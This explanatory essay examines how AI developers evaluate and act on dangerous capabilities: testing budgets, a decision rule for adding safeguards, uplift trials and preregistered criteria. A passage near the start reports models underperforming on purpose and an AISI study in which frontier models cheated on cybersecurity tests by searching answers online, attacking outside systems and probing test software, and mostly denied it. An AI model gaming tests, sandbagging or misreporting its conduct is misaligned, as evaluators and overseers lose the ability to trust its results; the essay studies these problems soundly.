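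A small testing budget alone can hide much of what a model can do. AISI reports that no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to The Decoder, about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks in AISI's research on budgets were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each proportional increase in computing brought a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't mention elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration.

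Models can also underperform on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to. But dangerous-capability scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The models searched for answers online, attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for leaks. AISI checks the runs by hand before it publishes capability results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less.

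Thorough elicitation can inflate a score by overfitting to the test questions. ImageNet's organisers tried to prevent the same problem by limiting entries. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70–80%, and reporting results only for a separate part the testers have not seen.

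### When to act on a suspicion

A developer that can't be certain still has to decide whether to add safeguards. The answer depends on the probability p that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and on the costs of two mistakes. A false alarm costs F, which includes delays, lost sales and refusals of legitimate requests. A miss costs M, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets out the standard comparison:

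expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of waiting = p × M

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the developer should act when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million, a miss costs $90 million, and the developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its model has crossed the threshold. Adding safeguards has an expected cost of $8.5 million (85% of $10 million), and waiting has an expected cost of $13.5 million (15% of $90 million). The developer should add the safeguards, even though the model has probably not crossed the threshold.

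*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970 and points out that the cut-off is an economic quantity, so it must change when the stakes change. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses the same reasoning to decide whether a factory process meets a required standard. For security alerts, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 9.1%. British police chiefs made the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they changed the match setting.

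The rule concerns what a developer should do, which can differ from what it should say. If its estimate is 15%, the honest announcement is that it is taking a precaution. "Cannot rule out" is vague because it could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. If the developer published its estimate and its cut-off, others could at least argue with both.

They would certainly argue about how much harm each error does. If the harm from a miss (M) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F), the cut-off drops to 1%, and if the two are equal, it rises to 50%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened. The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high.

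The simple rule also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a share s of the harm, the cut-off becomes F ÷ (F + s × M). When M is nine times F and safeguards prevent half the harm, the cut-off rises from 10% to 18%. Imperfect safeguards are a realistic worry. In Zhang and colleagues' trial of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

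Irreversible errors are a reason to move the cut-off the other way. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall the model, update its filters or monitor its use. Missing a dangerous capability in such a model could do far more harm than missing it in one the company can switch off.

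The rule inevitably produces frequent false alarms. Even if a developer's probabilities are accurate, nine out of ten alarms raised at a probability of 10% will be false. If people stop believing the alarms, later ones will do less good, and F should include that loss. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, argues that AI companies' repeated warnings have already made the public suspicious. Jones's examples are mostly predictions of extinction and job losses, which are much broader than a statement about one model's test results, but few members of the public are likely to distinguish between the two.

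Commercial motives make a company's own estimate of p harder to trust. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as advertising for the technology's power. But a developer that declares a dangerous capability may have to delay a profitable product or pay for expensive security. The companies that announced human parity had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but with dangerous capabilities an outsider can't assume whether a company is inclined to overstate or understate.

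### Early declaration or demonstrated harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait.

Some politicians have asked for evidence of actual harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill because there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind it was meant to prevent. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection. The history of parity claims gives this position some support, since impressive test results often meant less than they seemed to. The gap between models' exam scores and the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also gives it some support.

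*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that too high a standard of proof can stop the evidence from appearing. If governments refuse to require transparency until somebody has proved harm, companies can keep private the information that would settle the matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers broadly agree, also asks policymakers to set up developer reporting that would generate evidence.

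Requiring demonstrated harm also works much better for some dangers than for others. Minor frauds happen often enough for a government to count them and adjust its rules. But there may be no smaller incidents before a weapon kills thousands, and the absence of past attacks is weak evidence that a model released last week is safe.

Early declaration has its own problem, because a developer may never be able to stop declaring. Zhang's paper on threat actors recounts that the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and warned that ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. If developers say they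 "cannot rule out" danger for every new model, readers can no longer use the phrase to tell which models are dangerous.

One compromise is to agree on responses in advance. Transformer describes a proposal by prominent researchers for a blueprint that links particular capabilities or demonstrated harms to particular policies, and compares the proposal with the "if-then commitments" in developers' own policies.

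The decision rule suggests how such a blueprint could satisfy some people on both sides. In the invented figures below, a miss counts as a loss of 90 units, and the cut-off for each response, considered alone, is F ÷ (F + s × M).

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Share of harm prevented (s) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the test results to a regulator | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Limit access to the riskiest functions | 10 | 80% | 12% |
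| Halt development | 90 | 100% | 50% |

A government could reasonably require a report when the evidence is thin and still want much stronger evidence before it halts a company's work. The two camps would still disagree about the numbers, especially for the last row. But evidence that is too weak to justify a halt may still be enough to require a report.

### Whose uplift to measure

Speech recognisers and face matchers had good average scores that hid high error rates for some groups. The average result of an uplift trial can likewise hide a large effect on one group. Suppose 90% of participants have no laboratory training and succeed 1% of the time with or without a model, while the model raises the success rate of the trained 10% from 20% to 40%. The average rises from 2.9% to 4.9%, which looks harmless, but the people most able to do damage succeed twice as often with the model.

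Gupta and colleagues' study shows why it matters to report results separately for each type of attack. Its 527 participants planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The study found material uplift only for radiological attacks. In its summary table, the overall result is below the required level and the radiological result is slightly above it. Amazon then added training and filters, and reported that the model no longer met the criteria when retested.

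The same study also illustrates the difference between matching an expert and providing uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases, but the study found no material uplift for chemical attacks.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with no scientific education (except in the nuclear scenario, which had no minimum) because they thought such people couldn't use the model's advice. They also excluded experts, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without it. Excluding experts makes sense for capability thresholds about novices, but not for OpenAI's Critical level in biology or Anthropic's rule on novel weapons, which concern what a model adds for people who already know a lot. A developer with both kinds of threshold needs trials with novices and trials with experts.

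Trials should also account for language. A model might refuse a request in English but answer the same request in a language its developer tested less, or it might give worse help to people who can't write in English. A trial with only English speakers would measure neither effect.

Having fewer people in each group is a serious obstacle to comparing more groups. So few participants succeeded at most tasks that Hong and colleagues could compare subgroups only on the cell-growing task. They found no sign that the model's effect depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with AI models, but a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate difference. Checking enough subgroups will also produce an alarming result by chance.

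Zhang's paper on threat actors proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they test, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Even three levels of each would give 729 combinations, too many for any developer to test. Developers could choose two or three in advance, either because a capability threshold names them or because they seem most dangerous. This would keep the trials affordable and prevent researchers from picking a convenient group after seeing the results.

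### Criteria fixed before the test

The same logic applies to the whole decision. Carro et al. (2026) propose that researchers preregister AI evaluations, as medical researchers do for trials. Under their procedure, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators circulate a plan for review, file it in a public time-stamped repository, run pilot tests, and document any changes before collecting the full data. NAAIMES goes further and describes drafting reports of the results before the evaluators start work on the model. A company that did this could not credibly claim, after seeing a high score, that the test had never been very important.

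A criterion fixed early can still be a poor one. One of Gupta and colleagues' criteria compared the experts' estimates of success with the share of past plots that led to the use of a weapon. That share was 7% for radiological plots (three of 42) and 55% for chemical plots. The radiological plans scored 23% and passed, but they would have failed by the chemical standard. The threshold was lowest for the types of weapon that past attackers had most often failed to use, and the comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed.

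Their main criterion required a statistically significant improvement, corrected for the number of comparisons. This guards well against false alarms but makes misses more likely. A developer that takes a non-significant result to mean the threshold has not been crossed may be acting as though false alarms were worse than misses. Most people assume the opposite about mass-casualty weapons. A more consistent approach would be to set the smallest uplift that matters, estimate the probability that the true uplift exceeds it, and compare that probability with the cut-off.

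Criteria also go out of date, as some of OpenAI's biology tests did. When that happens, a developer can announce new criteria before it tests the next model and report results under both the old and new criteria for a while.

Outsiders could take over some of this work. Most experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that several parties should set thresholds, but they were divided over exactly how. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes support routine, standardised uplift tests with records that auditors could check. The institutes could also maintain shared human baselines, so that developers don't each choose their own experts, pay and time limits. They would need early access to models and permission to publish, though some tasks would have to stay secret because the questions themselves are dangerous.

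Regulators have taken different approaches to openness. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it. A secret standard may keep developers from tuning their models to it, but it also prevents the public from checking whether officials changed the standard after seeing a result.
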